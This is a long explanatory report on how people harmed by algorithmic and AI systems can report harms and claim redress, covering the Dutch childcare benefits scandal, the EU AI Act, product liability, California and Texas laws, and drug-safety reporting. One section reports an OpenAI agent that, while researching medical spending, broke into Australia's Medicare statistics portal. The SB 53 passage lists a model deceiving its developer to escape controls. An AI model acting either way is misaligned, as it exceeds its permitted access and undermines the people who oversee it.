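The rate at which people report problems can also change over time, which makes trends misleading. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, but only if the bias in reporting is stable. Complaints about Tesla's braking more than doubled in the 11 weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation, even though Tesla released both of its updates around that time. NHTSA noted that complaints rose and fell with public events, such as the investigation's opening and news coverage, so much of the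 increase may have come from owners learning where to complain. The doubling of complaints to the CFPB in 2025 is equally hard to interpret, because credit repair firms and chatbots make it easier to complain, so complaints can rise even if the number of errors doesn't.

More complaints would not make a complaint count more representative if they came from the same kinds of people. An investigator who suspects a problem with a scoring system could instead draw a random sample of refused applications from the lender's files, which would include people who never complained, and check how many of the refusals in each group were wrong.

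## Compensation after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government has had to decide how much it owes each of tens of thousands of parents whom its tax authority wrongly treated as fraudsters, a kind of decision that neither the CFPB nor NHTSA makes for people who complain about companies. Dutch officials believed many old records were missing, so they relied largely on parents' accounts. This helped people who could not have proved their case with documents, but it also led to accusations that the government had paid thousands of people who were not victims.

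### How the tax authority pursued parents

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare, and it covers the largest share for those on low incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and checks afterward. For years, it could make a parent who failed to account for a few hundred euros of the cost repay the whole year's benefit, which might be more than €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

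Officials added to the harm by stopping payments before investigating and by losing documents that parents had sent. They also accused some parents of intent or gross negligence, which barred those parents from an affordable repayment plan.

A risk-scoring model helped to choose which applications to check. It was trained on past applications to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Until 2018, the model considered whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. A low income could also raise the score. Amnesty International found that the officials doing the checks were not told why an application had scored high.

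The model led to more checks on some groups, but it did not stop anyone's payments or set the amount to repay. If the law had been proportionate, a parent the model wrongly flagged might only have had to find some receipts. Without the model, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families, though perhaps different ones. An anti-fraud team also investigated childcare agencies and treated all of an agency's customers as suspects, even those without a high score from the model.

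Single parents, people on low incomes and people with a migrant background were overrepresented among the victims. Parents on low incomes received the largest benefits, so they faced the largest repayment demands and had the least savings to meet them. By the end of 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 parents' complaints of racial discrimination. It found indirect discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one and none in three, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). These parents chose to complain, so the rulings do not show how common discrimination was among all victims.

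### How the scandal came to light

Parents objected and went to court, but their objections could go unanswered for years, and judges usually sided with the tax authority. In 2014, about 300 parents who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven lost their benefits. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, could see that the authority had cut off a whole group without examining each case, which no single parent could see alone.

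In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticized the tax authority's treatment of these parents and called for compensation. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, warned in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws published a series of revelations. When parents obtained their files in 2019, some found many pages blacked out.

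In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect citizens. Palmen is now the state secretary (a junior minister) responsible for compensating the parents.

### One parent's claim for recognition

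Just before it resigned, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognized as a victim. Imagine a mother who lost €10,000 in benefit in 2013. She gave up her job because she could not pay for childcare, and later lost her home. Her claim would go through these steps:

1. She applies to the recovery agency, a separate organization within the benefits service. A quick first check may be enough for the €30,000.
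2. A personal case handler goes through the records year by year, asks for her account and writes it up.
3. The agency decides whether officials treated her unfairly in each year.
4. If it plans to reject any year, an independent committee reviews the decision. In 2025, the committee disagreed with the agency in slightly more than 3 percent of cases.
5. She receives an explanation for each year and, if the agency recognizes her as a victim, an apology.

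A letter to parliament of July 3, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), lists five signs of biased treatment that the agency looks for in the third step:

- stopping the benefit without an individual assessment
- asking for too many documents
- a "zero tolerance" investigation
- failing to ask for information that was missing
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity

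She can also qualify if officials applied the law too harshly or wrongly accused her of intent or gross negligence. None of these tests depends on whether the risk-scoring model selected her, so she does not have to prove anything about an algorithm she never saw. A similar test would help the refused loan applicant, who would not have to show how the score worked before asking whether the lender had treated the application properly.

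The agency would return the €10,000 and add 25 percent, or €2,500, for financial damage, plus €500 for distress for every half-year between the first bad news and its decision. If that took 12 years, she would receive €12,000 for distress and €24,500 in total, excluding interest and legal costs. The minimum raises this to €30,000. The agency could therefore take another five and a half years to decide without owing her any more under the formula.

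About 69,600 people applied, and by the end of 2025 the agency had recognized 43,753 of them as victims. Their average award was about €40,400, but 61 percent received no more than €30,000. About a third of the recognized parents (some 14,740) had failed the first check and succeeded only in the full assessment. The Ministerie van Financiën attributes this to the full assessment's extra time, information and room for parents to tell their story. The generous rules on missing letters, described below, may also be part of the reason.

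### Two routes for the rest of the damage

The basic award does not fully cover the mother's lost job and home. At first, she would have taken these losses to the damages commission, which estimated each parent's actual loss and advised the recovery agency how much to pay. The commission had issued only 1,403 recommendations by the end of 2025. It would have needed another 10 to 20 years to get through the claims, and it stopped taking new cases in February 2026.

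Engwirda (2025) argues that these procedures came to focus more on rules and figures than on the parents' needs. Many parents distrusted a process run by the organization that had harmed them. Some of them and Princess Laurentien set up a foundation called Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH, roughly "equal and dignified recovery").

SGH matches the mother with a volunteer "listening writer". The mother describes her life before the trouble began, what happened, where she is now and where she wants to go. Together they put the events in order and write them up as a "factual account". If the mother wishes, an independent damage analyst uses the account to work out what she lost, applying a fixed sum to each type of event, such as losing a job or a home. The mother receives an offer, reduced by what the recovery agency has already paid her for the same damage, and can sign a settlement.

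Since December 2025, the mother has also been able to enter the same events herself on a government website, MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), preferably with help from a lawyer or someone she trusts. If neither offer covers her loss, she can ask for an individual calculation.

| | SGH | MijnHerstel | Individual calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How she describes the damage | In conversation with a volunteer | On a website | With further evidence of her actual loss |
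| Link between the scandal and the damage | Normally assumed | Normally assumed | She must show that it is plausible |
| Amount | Fixed sum for each event | Fixed sum for each event | Estimate of her actual loss |
| Time to an offer | About three months, plus any wait to start | About one month | Probably longer than MijnHerstel |

In the two fixed-sum routes, a parent has to show that each event plausibly happened, sometimes with just an explanation and sometimes with supporting documents. Officials do not automatically assume a link if she repaid less than €2,000 a year for only one or two years, or if the authority quickly corrected its mistake. In those cases, she must either explain why a small repayment did so much damage or meet one of three conditions: she had a very low income, she lost the benefit while still using childcare, or she waited at least a year for it to be restored.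 The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter of March 17, sets out these rules.

The individual calculation is risky because the result may be lower than the fixed-sum offer, and she cannot go back to that offer. She also has to show what caused her losses, which can be very hard years later. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) describes a family in Nijverdal who won a ruling in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully. An independent examination linked the parents' and children's psychological problems to the scandal only in 2026, and the family was still fighting for compensation for their actual damage.

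### Delays, costs and satisfaction

Parents had filed more than 20,000 claims for additional damage by June 2026, and the government expected about 26,000 in total. It had paid only about 3,300 claims by March. SGH had planned for 14,000 settlements in 2025 but completed about 1,300.

Four in five parents choose SGH, even though MijnHerstel is faster, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In September 2026, SGH was completing about 300 claims a month but needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. It had about 7,250 claims in progress that summer, which would take two years at that rate even if nobody else applied. Parents wait 180 days before SGH takes up their claim, according to a member of parliament citing Trouw in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*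 (Moinat, 2026).

Parents can claim a penalty when the recovery agency misses a legal deadline. The agency had paid €59 million in penalties by the end of 2025, but the Council of State concluded in June 2026 that they no longer worked as an incentive. The payments compensate parents a little for waiting, but they don't help the agency find experienced lawyers, which it has struggled to do.

The program's budget was €11.3 billion at the end of 2025 and was heading toward €12 billion by October 2026, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The basic awards account for only about €1.8 billion of it. The rest pays for help with debts, payments of up to €10,000 to each child, additional damages, local support and the organizations that run the program. State Secretary Palmen told parliament that each year of delay would cost about €200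 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

Parents surveyed in the third quarter of 2025 gave the full assessment 7.1 out of 10 and their personal case handler 8.2. People who objected to a decision mostly found the staff helpful, but only a minority thought the final decision did justice to their situation. MijnHerstel scored 7.5 in its first month, before anyone had signed a settlement, so parents were rating the application process, not the result. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024) also reported high satisfaction with SGH's pilot. These scores suggest that a considerate case handler matters a great deal to parents, but they cannot show whether the amounts were fair.

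Some of the harm falls outside these routes. About 300 young people whom the authorities had removed from their homes as children asked parliament to have their files reviewed, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026). They still do not know the exact grounds for their removal. Statistics Netherlands found no evidence in 2022 that the scandal had made removals more likely overall, but a statistical comparison cannot show why a particular child was removed. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked the government about the ruling the following week.

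### The letters that officials thought were lost

The tax authority had often stopped a benefit, saying that the parent had not answered a letter. In 2020, officials knew that the anti-fraud team's cases had no central record of letters and replies, and they assumed that other files had the same gap. They could find copies only of letters sent from 2017 onward. The recovery agency therefore made it a rule to accept a parent's statement that no letter had arrived if it could not find a copy.

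The rule was fair given what officials knew at the time. The authority had chosen how to keep its records, and a parent cannot prove that a letter never came. Some parents had replied, but their answers could be missing because they had not used the standard form or because staff had mishandled papers the parents brought to an office.

But a record of letters did exist. Staff warned several times before 2024 that it was implausible for so many letters to have gone missing, and one pointed to information about letters sent in a certain period. Managers kept the rule each time. In the summer of 2024, they received a specific tip about a database of letters sent and replies received, which the benefits service was still using. Government auditors later examined the database (Auditdienst Rijk, *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties*,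 2026). In February 2026, the ministry told parliament that the information was considered accurate and complete (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that the government had wrongly compensated at least 20,000 parents. NRC relied on internal emails and memos and on conversations with seven people closely involved, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If the number is right, nearly half of the recognized parents should not have qualified, and their basic payments alone came to at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that ignoring warnings delayed help for real victims.

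The Ministerie van Financiën rejects the number, and one of its arguments is good. Once the agency had recognized a parent as a victim because of a missing letter, it stopped looking for other unfair treatment, so finding the letter now doesn't show that the parent was not a victim. The ministry's other argument is weaker. In July, it wrote that the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how anyone answered, but in March it had described a database that also recorded replies.

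Palmen has refused to reassess the parents because doing so would cause them great distress and delay the program. Parents who applied in good faith can keep their money, but the agency now uses the database in objections and court cases. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) reports that, in one such dispute, a court found that a family that had received almost €700,000 was not a victim, based on what is now known.

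### When an account should be enough

Demanding documents from the parents would have rewarded the tax authority for its poor records. An institution that holds the evidence, or has lost it, should have to show that it acted properly. If it cannot, a plausible account from the harmed person should be enough for compensation. The same principle would help a chatbot user whose conversation the company has deleted, or a loan applicant whose score the lender did not keep.

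The institution still has to look for the records, and keep looking when its own staff say the records exist. It can also check basic facts without doubting anyone's story. The recovery agency received 277 objections from rejected applicants who had no children or had never received the childcare benefit, and both facts can be checked without relying on lost letters.

Relying on parents' accounts becomes riskier as the payments grow. Two parents with the same losses could receive different amounts because one remembers more or has a better listener. Fixed sums reduce this problem, and since late 2025 SGH and MijnHerstel have used the same schedule of fixed sums. Before that, the routes had different rules, and some parents waited because they hoped a better route would open.

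SGH's settlements do not appear much more generous than those from a route that calculated each parent's damage individually. The median payment in SGH's settlements after the pilot was between €60,000 and €100,000, compared with €74,480 in the individual route. Different parents used the two routes, so this is only a rough check. SGH had also blamed the ministry's reviews for delays, and in August 2025 the ministry stopped approving each damage calculation. Quality checks now take place outside the individual claims, which is faster but makes it more important that the checks are independent and the results are published.

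An independent auditor could investigate the disputed 20,000 without putting any family through another assessment. The completed files already contain each parent's written account, so after a promise that nobody would have to repay anything, the auditor could compare the accounts in a random sample of files with the database. About 400 files would be enough to estimate how often the database contradicts the account the agency relied on, to within about five percentage points. Some parents whose accounts were contradicted would still have been victims on other grounds, so the auditor should also check for those grounds and count unclear cases separately.

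## Legal rights to report AI harm and claim for it

The Dutch parents got their own compensation program because their case became a national scandal. Most people harmed by an AI system have to use general laws, many of them new and some not yet fully in force. These laws treat reporting a harm, getting an answer and getting compensation separately, so an affected person may have a right to one but not the others.

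### Three articles of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes the "provider" that develops a system from the "deployer" that uses it. A firm that sells software for screening job applications is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. The Act calls a system "high-risk" if it is a safety part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or performs a task listed in an annex, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers.

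| | Article 73 | Article 85 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | The provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to a national authority | Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act | A person affected by certain high-risk decisions may ask the deployer for an explanation |
| What the affected person is owed | Nothing | No guaranteed answer | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
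| In force since | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| Practical effect in December 2026 | Little or none | Usable for the rules already in force | Little or none |

OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes a serious incident under Article 73 as one in which a high-risk system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73*, the provider must report the incident within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread violation or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. If the incident concerns fundamental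 rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights.

Nobody has to inform the harmed person. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a reportable incident. A refused applicant's case could therefore be reported and investigated, and the scoring system corrected, without the applicant ever hearing about it.

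Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that a complainant under Article 85 needs no special interest in the case, so anyone can complain, including a parent, a charity or a competitor. But the authority only has to take the complaint "into account" in its monitoring and handle it under its own procedures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. Complainants have stronger rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It requires a data protection authority to tell them about progress and the outcome, and lets them go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

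The AI Act gives national authorities a right to an answer when they ask the EU's AI Office to act against an AI system it supervises. The office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the best-known chatbots. It should tell the authority within four months whether it will act, but the person whose complaint prompted the request has no such deadline.

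### What the EU postponed

Articles 73 and 86 cover only high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

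The amendment doesn't change when Articles 73 and 86 start to apply or explain how they work in the meantime. An affected person could argue that the annex already shows which systems are high-risk. A company could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, which seems the better reading. Deployers' duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them is also postponed, so many people won't know they have anything to ask about.

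The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market by the new 2027 date only if the system's design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model, so in 2029 an employer could start using a screening product launched before that date and owe rejected applicants no explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products that were lawful at launch. The EU could still have kept the duty to explain decisions for old systems, because explaining a decision does not require rebuilding the product.

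People can already use Article 85 to complain about breaches of the rules that apply. Since August 2, these have included duties to be open about the use of certain AI systems, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes. Since December 2, they have also included a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers both apps made for this purpose and general image generators, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the generator and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards, including ways to correct reported misuse. A provider that ignores a report from a schoolgirl's mother will therefore find it harder to argue that its safeguards are reasonable.

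### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act does not give harmed people a right to compensation. Its preamble, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 170*, assumes that other EU and national laws already provide effective remedies. For physical and psychological injuries, the most important of these is the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. EU countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers claims about older products, so courts may have to decide when a major update makes an existing chatbot a new product.

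The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Makers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. People can claim without having bought or used the product, which helps people like the girls in Almendralejo. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

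Claimants can recover for death, physical injury, "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, damaged property, and lost data that they did not use for work. Distress alone is not enough. The preamble describes psychological damage as a medically certified condition that affects the person's general health and could require treatment. A delusion that put someone in a hospital would qualify, but weeks of severe shame over a fake nude might not without a diagnosis.

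Consider how such a chatbot user would prove the claim. They would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the user presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a saved conversation and a diagnosis, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
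- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, particularly because the technology is complex, the user only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

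The company can rebut each presumption. It would probably point to any earlier illness, as defendants in the American chatbot lawsuits can. It may also argue that a chatbot's answers are information, which is not a product under the preamble. The user would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answers. The disclosure rule could help the user obtain records that only the company holds.

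The directive does not help people whose only loss is a job or a loan. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, partly for such cases. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a claim the proposal would make easier. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims depend on laws written before employers used such software.

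### Reporting in California and Texas

Members of the public can report AI incidents to the state of California, but few will have an incident that qualifies. SB 53, the state's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to create a reporting mechanism for developers and the public. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

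The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's internal parameters, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes, which means a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident
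- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The Utah mother who complained to the FTC would probably have had no reportable incident under California's law, because a delusion is not a bodily injury and a chatbot that encourages one is not obviously out of its developer's control. Even a report that qualifies may go unread, because the office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The law doesn't require the office to reply to the sender. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the office must publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues describe both this law and New York's, which starts in 2027, as narrower than the EU's.

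Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect the same day as SB 53, requires the attorney general to run an online form where consumers can submit complaints. The law covers ordinary AI systems as well as the most powerful ones. After receiving a complaint through the form, the attorney general can demand information from the company, including what the system is for, what data it was trained on and how the company monitors it.

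The Texas law mostly bans intentional wrongs, such as building an AI system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Penalties go to the state, and harmed people can't sue under the Act. A complaint could lead to an investigation, which is more than the California form offers most people, but it wouldn't lead to compensation.

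### A rejected job applicant in Berlin and Dallas

Suppose a 52-year-old accountant in Berlin applies for a job and is rejected within minutes. She suspects that the employer's screening software marks down older applicants.

She can first use the GDPR to ask the employer what data it holds about her and whether a computer made the decision. The employer normally has one month to reply, and up to three in complicated cases. If the software decided alone, or a recruiter relied heavily on its score, she is entitled to meaningful information about how it reached the result. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, describes how the EU's highest court strengthened this right. A woman in Austria had been refused a phone contract after an algorithm rated her financially unreliable, and the company invoked trade secrets.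 The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used.

But if a recruiter weighed the score against other information, the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 could fill this gap because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, even if a person made the final choice. AlgoSoc published a commentary arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it remains in the shadow of the GDPR. Article 86 would make the most difference in cases like this one, but the accountant cannot rely on it before December 2027, and may never be able to if the software is an old model.

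A complaint might get her further. A data protection authority would have to update her within three months. The AI Act authority would have no such duty, and she might struggle to tell it what the employer had done wrong. BEUC's paper says that "a right to complain without actionable information is not effective." It proposes that people first get an explanation they can use to complain, and that a deployer who refuses to explain should have to give reasons by a fixed deadline.

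To claim compensation, the accountant would have to use discrimination law. If she can establish facts that suggest age discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. But in 2012, in a case brought by Galina Meister, the EU's highest court ruled that a rejected applicant has no general right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. A judge may still count a complete refusal to provide information against the employer. German law also normally gives her only two months after the rejection to make a written claim, so the employer's answer under the GDPR could come too late. If she would not have got the job even without discrimination, her compensation for the discrimination itself is at most three months' salary.

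Her case is most likely to stall when she needs to compare her treatment with that of other applicants. Even an excellent explanation of her own score would not show how the software treated younger people with the same qualifications. An equality body might find out, because the amended AI Act lets it ask the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, for documents that companies must keep. The regulator must obtain them if necessary. But the duty to keep most of those documents for hiring systems starts in December 2027.

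If she lived in Dallas, she might use the Texas complaint form, but the law's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context. If the attorney general took up her case anyway, he would have to prove that someone intended to discriminate. Under the Act, unequal results alone do not prove intent, so it might not cover software that had learned from past hiring decisions to prefer younger applicants. She would receive no money even if the attorney general won.

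Under federal employment law, she also has 300 days from the rejection to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and can later sue. In court, her lawyers could demand the employer's records on other applicants, which the accountant in Berlin could not get by asking for an explanation. In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley, who had been rejected for more than 100 jobs, to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination case against Workday, a maker of hiring software. Such a case brings many people's experiences together, but it is slow and expensive. Courts also disagree about whether rejected applicants can sue under the federal age discrimination law when an employer did not intend to discriminate.

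### When OpenAI told Australia

A duty to report or inform is only useful if somebody notices the incident and passes the news on. This took almost three months in an Australian case, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from emails and text messages released to parliament.

On June 19, 2026, OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of earlier test and training runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next day and confirmed the weakness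 on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and the public learned of it later that month.

It is harder to say when the affected people were told, because there may not have been any patients to tell. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that the company had no indication of access to personal details. Services Australia, the organization directly affected, waited 83 days to be told, and OpenAI already had a record of the incident for the last 29 of them.

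If the agent had copied patients' records, Australian privacy law would normally have required Services Australia to notify patients at risk of serious harm. But Services Australia could not warn anyone because it did not know about the breach. OpenAI knew, but would have had no obvious way to contact the patients. Any rule about informing affected people therefore needs an earlier deadline for the AI company to tell the organization that can identify those people.

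Australia plans to require faster reports. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that new AI laws starting in 2027 might include mandatory reporting. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* says that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologized to members of parliament in October. On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

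The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented mandatory reporting as settled. Its examples of what would be reported are misbehaving AI systems and cyber incidents caused by agents, and it does not mention informing the people they affect. The government has not published the review's findings. When it drafts the law, it could add a duty to inform affected people and a way for the public to report, as it already has for intimate images through the eSafety Commissioner.

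### Should reporting duties stay narrow?

Legislators had reasons to keep these duties narrow. Reports cost money to investigate and write, and the cost falls hardest on small companies. According to the EU's July amendment, delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had already made compliance more burdensome than expected. An authority can also receive too many reports, as the surge in complaints to the CFPB suggests, and miss the few that warn of a disaster. And a detailed report may reveal trade secrets, a security hole, or private facts about the harmed person.

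Another objection is that broad reporting duties, backed by fines, could lead companies to hide their mistakes. Regulators might learn more from a narrow duty to report disasters, with a separate confidential channel for lesser problems, than from a broad duty that companies try to avoid.

These are good arguments for limiting what companies must report, but much weaker ones for limiting what the public may report. California's office can sort public reports by severity without requiring each sender to show that a catastrophe occurred. Other industries already use several reporting channels. Wei and Heim found that the US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, and that MedWatch, the US system for reporting problems with medicines, has different forms for different groups. In China, a 2023 regulation requires generative AI services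 to give users a way to report problems to the company, which leaves less sorting to the state.

Confidentiality does not justify leaving a complaint unanswered. An authority can keep a company's source code secret and still tell the person who complained that it received the complaint, whether it opened a case and how the case ended. Most of these updates could be automated. Investigating every complaint would be expensive, but telling someone that the authority will not investigate costs little and lets them try a court or another agency before a deadline passes.

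Informing people who never complained takes more judgment, because a false alarm can frighten them needlessly and an early warning can alert a suspect. A reasonable rule would require a company or authority to tell affected people once it can identify them, has good reason to think the system harmed them, and knows of something they could still do about it. The rule would allow a short delay if the police need one. Under that rule, nobody would have written to Medicare patients in September 2026. But if an investigation found that a hiring system had wrongly rejected older applicants, the employer would have to write to each of them while they could still claim.

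## Turning individual reports into evidence about an AI system

An employer can't write to the older applicants its software wrongly rejected until somebody finds out that the software treats older people worse. Each applicant has seen only one rejection, which isn't enough to show this. Medicines regulators have a similar problem, because one patient's headache could have many causes. For decades they have looked for side effects by comparing large numbers of reports.

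### What patients add to doctors' reports

Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), collects reports of suspected side effects through its Yellow Card scheme. For about 40 years, only health professionals could send reports, until the scheme opened to patients in October 2005. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) compared the 5,180 reports patients sent over the next two years with 20,949 from professionals.

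Patients used a median of 45 words to describe a reaction, compared with 15 for professionals. In a sample that the researchers read closely, 34 percent of patients' reports described an emotional effect, compared with 7 percent of professionals'. Some of the extra detail helps show what caused the reaction. In 26 percent of the sampled reports, patients said the reaction had eased when they stopped taking the drug, and in 7 percent they said it had come back when they started again.

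About 58 percent of each group's reports included a reaction that the MHRA classes as serious, although professionals reported more hospital stays and deaths. The median delay before reporting was 104 days for patients and 28 for professionals, but most patient reports did not record the delay.

The researchers then looked for signals, which are pairs of a drug and a reaction that appear together more often than expected from reports about other drugs.

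| | Professionals' reports | Patients' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Different pairs of drug and reaction | 28,775 | 16,566 |
| Pairs that produced a signal | 1,939 (6.7%) | 649 (3.9%) |
| Share of signals that involved a serious reaction | 48% | 28.5% |

Only 4,340 pairs appeared in both sets of reports, so patients and professionals were mostly telling the regulator about different things. Combining the two sets produced 508 signals that neither had produced alone, but 186 of the professionals' signals disappeared. For serious reactions missing from the official product information, combining the sets added 47 signals and removed eight.

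Adding patients' reports to doctors' reports can hide a signal. Suppose nausea appears in 8 percent of doctors' reports about one drug and 2 percent of their reports about other drugs, a fourfold difference. If patients send just as many reports and mention nausea in 10 percent of them whatever the drug, the combined figures are 9 and 6 percent, only a 1.5-fold difference. Analysts can avoid missing the signal by also testing the doctors' reports separately.

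A signal is a reason to investigate, and many signals turn out to be false. Avery and colleagues did not track how the regulator responded to the new signals, and named this as the first priority for further research. More recent evidence answers only part of that question. In November 2025, the MHRA said that the public had become the largest contributor to the scheme, which had collected more than 1.3 million reports. Over the previous year, reports had informed safety advice on weight-loss medicines and triggered the recall of a mislabeled batch of paracetamol, but the agency did not say how many of those reports came from patients.

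French data from 2011 to 2020 suggest a larger difference in seriousness between patients' and professionals' reports than Avery and colleagues found. According to *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance*, about 26 percent of 67,526 patient reports concerned serious reactions, compared with 63 percent of 371,653 reports from professionals. Almost 80 percent of the patient reports were about women or girls. So although patients' reports are a good source of new information, they don't accurately represent everyone who takes a medicine.

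### How people misread vaccine reports

The United States has a similar system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, even if nobody knows whether the vaccine caused it. Officials look for problems that occur unusually often after a particular vaccine, and researchers then investigate with better data, such as medical records.

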